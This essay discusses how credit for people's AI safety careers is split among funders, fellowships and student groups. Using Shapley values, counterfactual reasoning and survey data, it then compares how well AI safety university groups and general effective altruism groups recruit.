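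David Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, doubts that funders are often in Alice's position. He calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" approach where parties cooperate, and argues that EA funders are now large enough for others to change their plans in response. Even a funder that moves last this year will deal with the same people next year. This applies especially to Coefficient Giving, because smaller donors may choose not to fund a fellowship they expect it to pay for, so their decisions aren't fixed.

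A reader answered Manheim with an example about three vaccine teams, which applies equally well to three programmes trying to recruit the same student. Each programme would spend 2 units and have an independent 50 percent chance of recruiting him, and his career is worth 8 units however many of them succeed. The expected gain after costs is 2 if one programme tries, 2 if two try, and only 1 if all three do. If all three try, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. So if each programme went ahead whenever its Shapley value was positive, all three would try, and they would waste half of the possible gain. Another reader pointed out that a positive value only shows that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that a programme should compare it with its other options. The simplest solution is for the programmes to agree who will approach him.

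The Shapley method also needs more information than we have. Each of Kidd's seven influences could have been present or absent, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and we have observed only one. Estimating the counterfactual impact of every influence takes seven guesses about his life, each with one influence removed. A full Shapley calculation takes 127, including what he would have done if he had read *The Precipice* and gone to Icecone but encountered nothing else on the list. Manheim concedes that the method needs information about other parties' strategies that funders don't have.

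Finally, as Mira's case showed, the shares depend on who counts as a party. In Sempere's vaccination example, an Indian state government provides vaccines and a charity sends reminders, which lead to another 500,000 vaccinations. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten separate bodies, all of them necessary, even though the charity's work is the same. A course could exploit this by listing its teachers and its curriculum writers as separate parties. If the recruit needed the teachers, the writers and the group, the group's share would fall from a half to a third, and the course's combined share would rise to two thirds.

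### Credit for the funder and credit for the programme

Bergal says her team has funded MATS, BlueDot and university groups, among others, though she doesn't say which of them it was funding when Kidd took part. All three could include Kidd in their reports, so a funder that added up its grantees' figures might count him three times. Counting each person once, as the 60 percent figure from the 2023 survey does, avoids this.

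Dividing credit between a funder and the programme it pays for is harder. If the programme couldn't have run without the grant and nobody else would have paid, both were necessary and each gets half the credit. If a second funder was ready to step in, the programme was still necessary, but only one of the two funders was needed, as in the earlier case of the group, the course and the grant. The programme then gets 2/3 and each funder gets 1/6, even though only one of them paid.

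Sempere gets a similar result for malaria nets. A charity spends $1 million on them, but if it hadn't, the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on them, money it had no other use for. The department's Shapley value is $250,000 worth of nets, although it bought none. This is a defensible way to recognise that the charity was partly replaceable, but few people would accept it as a description of who paid for the nets.

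Counterfactual impact accounts for the second funder more naturally, provided the evaluator considers how the other parties would have responded. If another donor would have covered the whole cost of a fellowship, Coefficient Giving's grant adds no fellows. Its effect is whatever the other donor does with the money saved, which might be anything from funding a second fellowship to personal spending.

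A funder's costs also depend on which decisions it controls. In an example from the replies to Savoie, two organisations must each spend $6 for their joint work to raise $10. If one will certainly go ahead, giving $6 to the other is a good deal. A donor who has to pay for both would spend $12 to raise $10. If the first organisation will spend its $6 only because the donor has funded the second, the donation causes the first to spend money badly. The same could happen with a student group and the course its members go on to take, so a large funder should work out the combined cost per recruit of both grants before approving either.

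### What evaluators have done about it

In the same discussion, someone from 80,000 Hours wrote that it rarely claims more than 30 percent of the impact of a career change. It usually assumes that the person would have made the same move eventually and that its help brought the move forward by six months to four years. The writer thought this restraint made it hard for the combined claims to exceed 100 percent. It does help, but if the organisations behind all seven of Kidd's influences claimed 30 percent each, the total would still be 210 percent.

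Another commenter said that Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had asked campaigning organisations how much credit they deserved for a policy change. They gave answers like "40%", which nobody could interpret. Founders Pledge found it more useful to ask when the change would have happened without them. A recruit could answer the same question about her own career. Her answer would still be a guess, but a date is easier to interpret than a percentage.

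In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy usually split shared credit in half. Anna Salamon of CFAR recommended this ratio for workshops that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and CFAR had run together. An even split matches the Shapley value if both parties were necessary or if either would have been enough, but not in less symmetrical cases. For example, if 80,000 Hours had a second coach who would have given a respondent the same advice, 80,000 Hours should get 2/3 of the credit for the coaching instead of the usual half.

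The limit of four top factors (five for about 20 people who tested an early version) stopped anyone from handing out unlimited credit on that measure. The scores for the 34 listed influences had a weaker safeguard, the cap of three on "helped me a lot". Without this cap, an enthusiast could have given every influence 10 points, or 340 in total. With it, the maximum was

(3 × 10) + (31 × 3) = 123 points

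while a more reserved person might have given 20. Two people with equally valuable careers could therefore still contribute very different amounts of credit, even before the team applied its weights.

Open Philanthropy's own score had a double-counting problem that neither method could solve. Someone who gave 80,000 Hours 10 points for its careers advice, and Open Philanthropy another 10 for funding 80,000 Hours, would have credited the same advice twice. This was one reason the team advised mostly ignoring Open Philanthropy's rank. However, the team still included Open Philanthropy's points in the total when it calculated everyone else's shares, which made those shares slightly smaller but didn't change their order.

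### Introducing people and making them employable

Some of the disagreement over credit arises because programmes do different jobs. Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, came across EA and LessWrong at 14 through the same Harry Potter story as Kidd. At university he still found AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. On a call, 80,000 Hours persuaded him to try things out instead of waiting until he was certain, and it introduced him to people in the field. After graduating he did three internships in a row. He says the one at DeepMind had little direct impact, but showed him that AI safety was a real career in which he could learn real skills.

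Yudkowsky's story did a lot to introduce Nanda to these ideas but didn't make him employable. The internship also did a lot for him, almost entirely by making him employable. Hobbhahn already wanted to work on AI safety when the Long-Term Future Fund gave him personal grants, which resolved his worries about money and a stable career, so that "there was no excuse anymore". Researchers could separate these effects by surveying people about what made them want to do the work and what made them able to get a job doing it.

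If a recruit needed both a group to introduce her and a fellowship to train her, each gets half the credit, but a further grant may achieve far more at one than at the other. If a fellowship has 100 places and 500 applicants good enough to fill them, a student group that produces ten more such applicants will mostly change who gets in. Ten more places could put ten more people into the field, if there are jobs for them. If there were only 60 good applicants, the extra places would stay empty and the group would be the better investment. MATS, with several hundred serious candidates for about 120 offers, looks more like the first case, at least for junior researchers.

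Some programmes both introduce people to AI safety and prepare them to work in it. Kidd says that his university EA group introduced him to AI safety and also gave him experience of managing projects and building a field, which is close to what he does now. He told the podcast Into AI Safety that he had also held leadership roles in the Scouts. If both the group and the Scouts prepared him to run MATS, they should share the credit for that.

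## Whether AI safety groups recruited more than general effective altruism groups

Ryan Kidd credits a general EA group at his university with introducing him to AI safety, while Adam Kaufman credits Harvard's AI safety group, which focuses only on AI risk. Since about 2022, organisers and funders have argued over which kind of group is the better investment for someone who mainly wants more people working on AI risk. Supporters of AI safety groups have more striking numbers, but most are counts of applications.

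### What "recruited more" could mean

"Recruited more" could mean that a group attracted more applications, attracted more applicants with suitable skills, or had more people finish its course. It could also mean that more of those people got jobs in the field, or that more people got such jobs who would not otherwise have entered the field. Each of these counts can be divided by the hours or money spent. Here is an invented example of two groups at one university over a year.

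| | AI safety group | General EA group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| Applicants with a technical background | 60 | 6 | 10 to 1 |
| People who finish the course | 36 | 12 | 3 to 1 |
| People who later work in AI safety | 6 | 3 | 2 to 1 |
| Those who would not have entered otherwise | 2 | 2 | 1 to 1 |
| Organiser hours | 1,500 | 750 | 2 to 1 |
| Extra entrants per 1,000 hours | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1 to 2 |

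In this example, the AI safety group does much better than the EA group on applications but worse on extra entrants per hour. I chose the numbers, and different ones could put the AI safety group ahead on both measures. But there is a reason to expect its lead to shrink when only extra entrants are counted. A student who applies for a course on AI safety has usually heard of AI safety and may have been heading that way already, while a student who joins an EA group may have no opinion about AI.

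The bottom row is also a little unfair to the EA group. Some of its 750 hours were spent on members who will work on malaria or animal welfare, and the table doesn't count them as successes. That is the right way to count if you care only about AI safety, but few EA groups have that as their only aim.

### How many groups there are

A 2022 guide to starting AI safety groups counted more than 80 EA groups at universities and 16 groups with substantial AI safety activity, such as a reading group on alignment. By November 2022, its author thought about 30 groups had such activity.

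In early 2022, most AI safety groups were EA groups that also ran AI safety programmes. The guide included such groups in its count of 16, so the 80 and the 16 are not two distinct kinds of group. Its list has 17 entries, of which 13 are EA groups by name and another covers MIT's EA and AI safety clubs together.

They became more separate after that. A later guide, which summarises the opinions of organisers from 13 groups, put the number of AI safety groups worldwide at about 70 and noted that many had spun out of EA groups. Nobody seems to have a recent census of EA groups. One forum contributor remembered an older figure of around 200 university groups, while the Centre for Effective Altruism was supporting 72. Another contributor to the same discussion thought the total could be well under or well over 100, depending on how established a group had to be to count.

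In July 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to start new groups, reported that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group.

The two kinds of group now have different funders too. Open Philanthropy had already passed EA groups to the Centre when it closed its funding programme for university groups in July 2025 and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025) limits the fellowship to groups focused on AI safety or policy and refers EA groups to the Centre. According to Kairos, Pathfinder has since grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Comparing the two kinds of group therefore requires records from both Kairos and the Centre.

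### Five times as many applications

The best-known comparison is *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), where "CB" stands for community building. Its author had run an EA student group at Stanford and then helped set up MIT AI Alignment. The organiser reported that AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications in a year as EA programmes did, with similar amounts of outreach. The ratio was even higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen students who had excelled in international competitions or had significant research experience joined the AI safety programmes, but very few such students joined the EA ones.

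The organiser thought Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge had seen roughly the same thing, with slightly lower ratios. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon also described a lot of interest in AI safety there, and little overlap between attendees of AI safety and EA events. The commenter couldn't give a ratio because the two groups ran different kinds of event.

The pattern is plausible. According to the 2022 guide, most computer science students don't associate the name "effective altruism" with computers. The MIT organiser added that graduate students and professors engage more readily with a technical subject than with a movement, and that students who run a technical group learn things they can use in a research job. In the organiser's experience, many people who work full-time on AI risk are not mainly motivated by impartial altruism, so a group that asks newcomers to accept EA first will lose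 some who would have been happy to work on AI.

The ratio of five is much less certain than the direction. "Similar levels of outreach" is the organiser's judgement, and the same amount of publicity can reach very different people. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) describes organisers promoting their courses through the mailing lists and websites of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, asking well-connected students to message their friends, and presenting alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem. These are good ways to find olympiad medallists. If MIT's EA group spent the same number of hours at a general club fair, it would have met fewer medallists, regardless of its name.

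The two MIT groups were also recruiting on the same campus, so the AI safety group may have drawn applicants from the EA group. Suppose the AI safety programme got 100 applications and the EA programme got 20, and that 20 of the 100 would have applied to the EA programme if it had been the only one. On its own, the EA programme would then have had 40 applications, and the ratio would fall from 5 to 2.5. The lack of overlap at Carnegie Mellon doesn't rule this out, since students who have found the group they want have no reason to go to the other one.

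Georgia Tech provides better evidence that AI safety programmes reach new people. In spring 2022 its EA group ran an AI safety course for 33 participants, about 30 of whom had had no previous contact with the group. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the group had started only the previous August and most students had had no chance to meet it.

Applications to EA groups also depend heavily on how much help the organisers get. In July 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism began giving extra support to EA groups at ten leading universities, including MIT and Harvard. That autumn, applications for these groups' introductory courses averaged 32 a group, up from 14 the year before. An AI safety group with 70 applications would have had five times as many as the average EA group in 2023, but only about twice as many a year later. Some of the rise may be a recovery from a bad year,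 and the Centre had no full baseline. Still, the ratio can change too much in a year to be explained only by stable student preferences.

### ChatGPT and FTX

In November 2022, the scandal over FTX's collapse gave students a reason to avoid EA. Students also had a new reason to be curious about AI, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that month. The MIT comparison covers that academic year, so it can't separate the appeal of AI safety groups from the effects of the news.

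But students were already interested in AI safety before November 2022. The introductory course that the Harvard and MIT groups ran that autumn attracted more than 230 applicants. Applications must have closed well before November, because participants had reached the seventh and eighth weeks of readings by the time the organisers described the course. Oxford's AI safety group had drawn about 70 people to its first talk that spring. The MIT organiser also found that the FTX scandal had affected students' opinions of EA much less than expected, and cited a Rethink Priorities survey in which only 20 percent of people who had heard of EA had heard of FTX. So these events probably widened a gap that already existed.

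They make old ratios a poor guide to the present, though. When a subject is widely covered in the news, a club about it will get plenty of applications, and more of the applicants will have other ways to pursue their interest. In 2023, the MIT organiser listed the sudden attention to AI as a reason why outreach might matter less than it had six months before.

### What happened to the applicants

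Of the 230 people who applied in autumn 2022, about 130 enrolled at Harvard or MIT and about 60 were still attending near the end. The drop-out rate was significantly higher at MIT, the source of the ratio of five. The gap in people who finished a course was therefore probably smaller than the gap in applications, unless MIT's EA programme lost people just as fast. The organisers suspected that MIT's higher drop-out rate was due to the lack of an office, a late start and a local dislike of reading groups, all of which can be fixed.

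The effort was large. More than a dozen organisers contributed over ten hours a week each, on the course and on two retreats and an office. Over three months that comes to at least

12 × 10 × 13 = 1,560 hours

or 26 hours for each person still attending the course. Some of that time went to other programmes, so it isn't a clean cost per participant. No EA group seems to have published the same figures, so there is no way to tell whether 26 hours is high.

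Two students founded an AI safety group at the University of British Columbia in 2024, hoping to get one to three people excited about the subject. More than 50 took part in its programmes in the first year. Unusually, the founders, Lucy and Josh, also measured whether the course changed anyone's plans, as they report in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. They asked participants anonymously how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 among 22 people at the first session and 3.69 among 16 at the last, and the median was 3.5 both times.

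Even that small rise could have come from people leaving the sample. If the 16 who answered at the end had all answered the first time, and the six who were missing had started with an average of about 2.7, the average would have risen to 3.69 without anyone changing their mind. Josh had believed that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect many students, and he took the result as evidence against this.

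Even so, about seven former participants now work in AI safety. Josh guesses that the group helped cause at least some of these careers. The founders had hoped for four within two years, so they may have met that goal even if nearly half of the seven would have entered the field anyway. Most of the group's members were more interested in present-day problems such as bias and deepfakes than in the catastrophic risks its founders had in mind.

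Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has published the fullest record of any single group. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (Yixiong and Parv, 2025) reports over 160 applications for the group's technical course in 2024–25 and estimates that fewer than 20 percent of participants became engaged members. The following year the group received 359 applications for its technical and policy courses and accepted about 169 people. About half of the technical participants and 85 percent of the policy participants stayed to the end.

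The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative (2026) also counted more than 15 members who, since its previous update, had gone on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs at places such as MATS, Meta's alignment team and the AI evaluation organisation METR. Fifteen is 9 percent of the 169 people accepted that year, although some of the 15 will have joined earlier. The organisers call it an outlier year, and the count includes people who had fellowships rather than jobs.

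It is hard to judge how many of the 15 owed their start to the group. According to the organisers, almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, showed an interest in AI safety early on. This suggests that the group partly finds people who would have looked for something similar anyway. But early interest often comes to nothing. Parv had dinner with an organiser, became one within about a week, later did a fellowship, and is now chief of staff at METR. He might have ended up in AI safety without the group, but it's easy to imagine him missing the dinner and doing something else.

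I know of no EA group that has published a comparable list of members who entered AI safety. The closest thing is the Centre's targets for its pilot groups. Each year, each group was to have at least 50 students complete an introductory course and at least eight new "highly engaged" people take significant actions motivated by EA principles. Eight out of 50 is 16 percent, close to Georgia Tech's estimate, but the Centre's figure is a target. The eight could also presumably include people who didn't enter AI safety, such as a student who pledged a tenth of her income to malaria charities.

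The Kairos figure of 80 people in full-time roles doesn't supply the missing data either, because it includes former participants in a research mentoring programme as well as organisers of student groups. Kairos could count the two separately, but we would still learn little about the groups' ordinary members from the number of organisers who got jobs.

### The case for general groups

In a 2023 companion piece to the MIT organiser's argument, another community builder pointed out that the AI safety successes came from groups about a year old, at top universities, with exceptional organisers and a lot of money. These groups might not last, and other universities might not be able to copy them, whereas general EA groups had already survived several generations of students. The same writer observed that almost everyone at a recent summit had been influenced by an EA group, but this was to be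 expected because the summit was for organisers of university groups.

Later events support both sides. The Harvard and MIT groups are still going, and groups at the University of British Columbia and Georgia Tech have attracted plenty of people even though neither is among the most famous universities. On the other hand, a student reported in late 2022 that they had just helped start an AI safety group at the University of Southern California, yet in 2026 the Seeding Initiative listed that university among its priorities for finding a founder. New York University is on the same list, although its EA group was running AI safety activities in 2022. Both efforts seem to have lapsed, probably when the organisers graduated.

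Most of the 82 people who named a university group in the 2023 survey probably meant an EA group. The survey's table doesn't show how many did, but the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when few universities had a separate AI safety group and most clubs with AI safety programmes were EA clubs. The Seeding Initiative cites the survey as a reason to found AI safety groups, but the survey is better evidence for the general EA groups that came before them.

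Some of those general groups ran AI safety courses, so the 82 don't show that introducing people to effective altruism as a whole works better. For example, Georgia Tech's EA group counts as a general group, but someone who joined it in spring 2022 to read alignment papers was effectively joining an AI safety group.

The nine career stories that Bergal published alongside her survey figures include both kinds of group. Kidd, Neel Nanda and Catherine Brewer describe spending time with EA groups at university, and Rachel Weinberg, who founded the AI conference The Curve, started one. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, never had time for Stanford's EA group but knew its leaders, who later invited him to help with community building at MIT. Kaufman, Max Nadeau and Gabriel Wu credit the AI safety community at Harvard. Only Marius Hobbhahn's account mentions no student group.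 Nine hand-picked people can't show which kind of group did more, but the three who credit AI safety groups were all at Harvard, while the EA groups were at several universities.

Wu's story also shows how hard it was to separate AI safety groups from general effective altruism groups. When he arrived at Harvard, it had no formal AI safety group, only seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about threats to human survival. Somebody had given him *The Precipice*. He went to a long workshop in California, later became director of the AI safety group, and now works on alignment at OpenAI.

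General EA groups also produced many of the people who started AI safety groups. The MIT organiser had run an EA group, and the founders of the British Columbia group looked for teammates at their university's EA club. If an EA group trained the founder of an AI safety group, both groups helped produce the AI safety group's recruits. A funder who closed EA groups to pay for AI safety groups might therefore run short of founders a few years later.

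An AI safety group depends less on EA groups for organisers once it can train its own. More than 90 percent of the organisers and engaged members of Georgia Tech's AI safety group had taken its introductory course. The group asks promising graduates of the course to help run the next one, so it no longer needs an EA group to supply organisers.

### Whether EA recruits are better

Some defenders of general groups say they attract people who think more carefully about what to do. EA groups ask their members to compare problems and change their minds, while a student can join an AI safety group because she likes neural networks. The companion piece argued that someone with a very strong desire to help others will get more from a community, since that desire tends to shape a whole life. A commenter on the MIT organiser's post added that people who join EA often give it a good part of their time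 for many years, and that nobody yet knew whether members of AI safety groups would do the same.

The MIT organiser partly agreed, saying that AI safety groups had emphasised truth-seeking less and that strong moral commitments might turn out to matter more for long-term career changes than excitement about AI. But the organiser thought, with low confidence, that the most involved students were asking how to reduce the risk as much as possible rather than which problem was the most fun.

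In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed 54 people working on AI safety and got 19 replies. Most respondents thought that engaging with EA generally improved people's AI safety work, for instance by encouraging them to take risks seriously and set sensible priorities. Some also mentioned harms, such as steering promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive work. The 14 who gave a rating were mildly positive on average, at 4.9 on what appears to be a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral.

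The Centre's staff warned that they were less likely to know experts who think EA makes the work worse. The question was also about quality, so the answers don't show which kind of group recruits more people. A majority of respondents favoured separate EA and AI safety student groups at the top 20 universities, but were unsure about the top 100. This makes sense if organisers are scarce, because Harvard can find two good teams while a smaller university may have only one student willing to run a group.

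For that student, her abilities probably matter more than the averages. The companion piece recommended that organisers choose the group they would run well, because an excellent EA group could easily bring more people into AI safety than a mediocre AI safety group. Running an AI safety group requires knowing the subject well enough to interest doctoral students, and many good EA organisers don't know it that well.

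### Whether a student club is the right tool

Another objection applies to both kinds of group. In 2022, when many EA organisers were considering turning their groups towards AI safety, one writer on the EA Forum argued that they should leave their groups and do recruitment instead. The writer said that it is hard to sustain a community when fewer than 1 percent of its members will find jobs in the field, and that recent hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood Research had attracted about 100 applicants for each post. Groups also spend much of their time on socials and room bookings. Sending students to an online course, a workshop and then a fellowship might achieve most of the same results with far less effort.

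An organiser from Georgia Tech replied that the companies had listed so few requirements that many unqualified people applied. Ordinary AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get, and students are more likely to stay with a local group that meets in person.

The prediction of less than 1 percent looks too pessimistic so far. The rate was about 14 percent at British Columbia (7 of roughly 50 participants) and 9 percent at Georgia Tech (15 of 169). These groups chose to publish their results, and the field has grown a lot since 2022, but chance or selective reporting would have to explain a very large gap.

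The objection is stronger when it concerns organisers' time. The 2022 guide estimated that a student could advertise an online AI safety course to her computer science department in a couple of hours. If that persuaded even one person to finish the course, it would have taken two hours, compared with 26 at Harvard and MIT. She would miss the friendships and retreats that Kaufman and others say changed their minds, but a busy student might reasonably decide she can spare only two hours.

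Clubs seem to do worst at advanced training. Georgia Tech ran self-study cohorts based on ARENA's curriculum, but only two of about 40 participants still work with the group, which has dropped the programme. At British Columbia, two people came to a project event held the week before final exams. The organisers of the 13 groups broadly agreed that it was better to refer members to research programmes such as SPAR and MATS. Clubs therefore complement fellowships more than they compete with them, and a club that tries to do both jobs will probably disappoint its best members.

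### From entry through EA to direct entry

Bergal thinks that before 2023, many more of the people doing impactful AI safety work got involved through effective altruism than directly through AI safety. She thinks it is now more common for people to encounter AI safety straight away. Her team funds much of this work and has talked to many of the people in it, so she has a good view of the field, but she gives no count to support this judgement.

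Her second remark could mean that direct entry is more common than it used to be, or that it is now more common than entry through EA. The first reading is very likely true. There were few separate AI safety groups in early 2022 and about 70 a few years later, so far more students can now learn about AI safety without encountering EA first. People are also now drawn to the field by news such as the attack on Hugging Face, which they can hear about without joining an EA group. The second reading is plausible too, but confirming it would require counting how many people entered by each route.

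No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to show whether AI safety groups recruited more people than general effective altruism (EA) groups. Georgia Tech reports its applicants' degree levels but not how many had been involved in EA. Kairos reports what prompted people's interest but not what share gave each answer. A useful survey would ask people in AI safety jobs when they first took the subject seriously and whether they had already been involved in EA by then. Grouping the answers by year would show whether people with no earlier EA involvement became the majority in 2023, earlier, or not at all.

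People who enter AI safety directly may still have had help from EA. For example, a student might join an AI safety club in 2026, never hear the words "effective altruism", and get a job at METR two years later. Judged by first contact, she didn't come through EA. But a former EA organiser may have founded her club, and Kairos may have paid for its food with money from Coefficient Giving. If the club wouldn't have existed otherwise, EA community building may have had a large counterfactual impact on her career, even though she wouldn't credit it.

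AI safety organisers have reasons to play down their groups' connection to EA. In a structured workshop discussion with about 15 organisers, nine voted against the view that it was fine to co-host socials with their university's EA club, and the equivalent of three and a half voted for it. Some worried that EA's reputation would put off students who were curious about AI, or that each club would scare away the other's members. Others saw benefits in working together, especially where the same people ran both clubs. If organisers increasingly keep the clubs apart, surveys of influences will record less of whatever EA contributes behind the scenes.

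### How to find out

The easiest improvement would be to split the 82 answers in the 2023 survey by type of group. Coefficient Giving has the original responses, and many of them presumably name a particular group. Someone could sort these into EA groups, AI safety groups and EA groups that ran AI safety programmes, and publish the three totals without identifying anyone. The totals would cover 2020 to 2022, when AI safety groups had barely started, so they would be a fairer test of general groups than of AI safety groups.

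For more recent years, Kairos and the Centre could each follow everyone who applied to a group's introductory course in the same term at the same universities. They would record what each applicant planned to do before the course and what they were doing three years later, along with the hours and money each group had spent. Comparing groups of the same age would remove older groups' head start. That head start matters somewhat less than it once did, since Kairos now thinks its most promising participants start doing useful work within five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years.

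Following applicants still wouldn't show what would have happened without the groups. Varying which universities get a group would be a better test. The Seeding Initiative lists 36 priority universities and can't approach them all at once, so it could choose the order by lottery. To compare the two kinds of group, the Initiative and the Centre could offer help with an AI safety group at 12 universities and with an EA group at another 12, and wait a few years before offering help at the rest. They would then count all the graduates from each university who entered AI safety, including those who had never joined a group. This would avoid the problem at MIT, where one group may have taken members from the other.

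Suppose universities with an AI safety group produced an average of four entrants a year and those with an EA group three. After one year the totals would be 48 and 36. If entrants arrive at random, the standard error of the difference is

√(48 + 36) ≈ 9.2

and a difference of 12 could easily be luck. After three years the totals would be 144 and 108, and the difference of 36 would be more than twice its standard error of about 16. In practice the study would need longer than this, because universities differ in how many suitable students they have.

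The other difficulty is that nobody can assign a founder to a university. At some universities nobody would accept the offer, and a student who wanted to run an AI safety group might make a poor EA organiser. The study would therefore measure the effect of offering help, which is what a funder controls. A few of the universities already have one of the two kinds of group. The University of Pennsylvania had an EA group in the Centre's 2024 pilot and is on the Seeding Initiative's list, so the study could only measure there what an AI safety group adds to an EA group. That may be more useful to a funder that already pays for EA groups.
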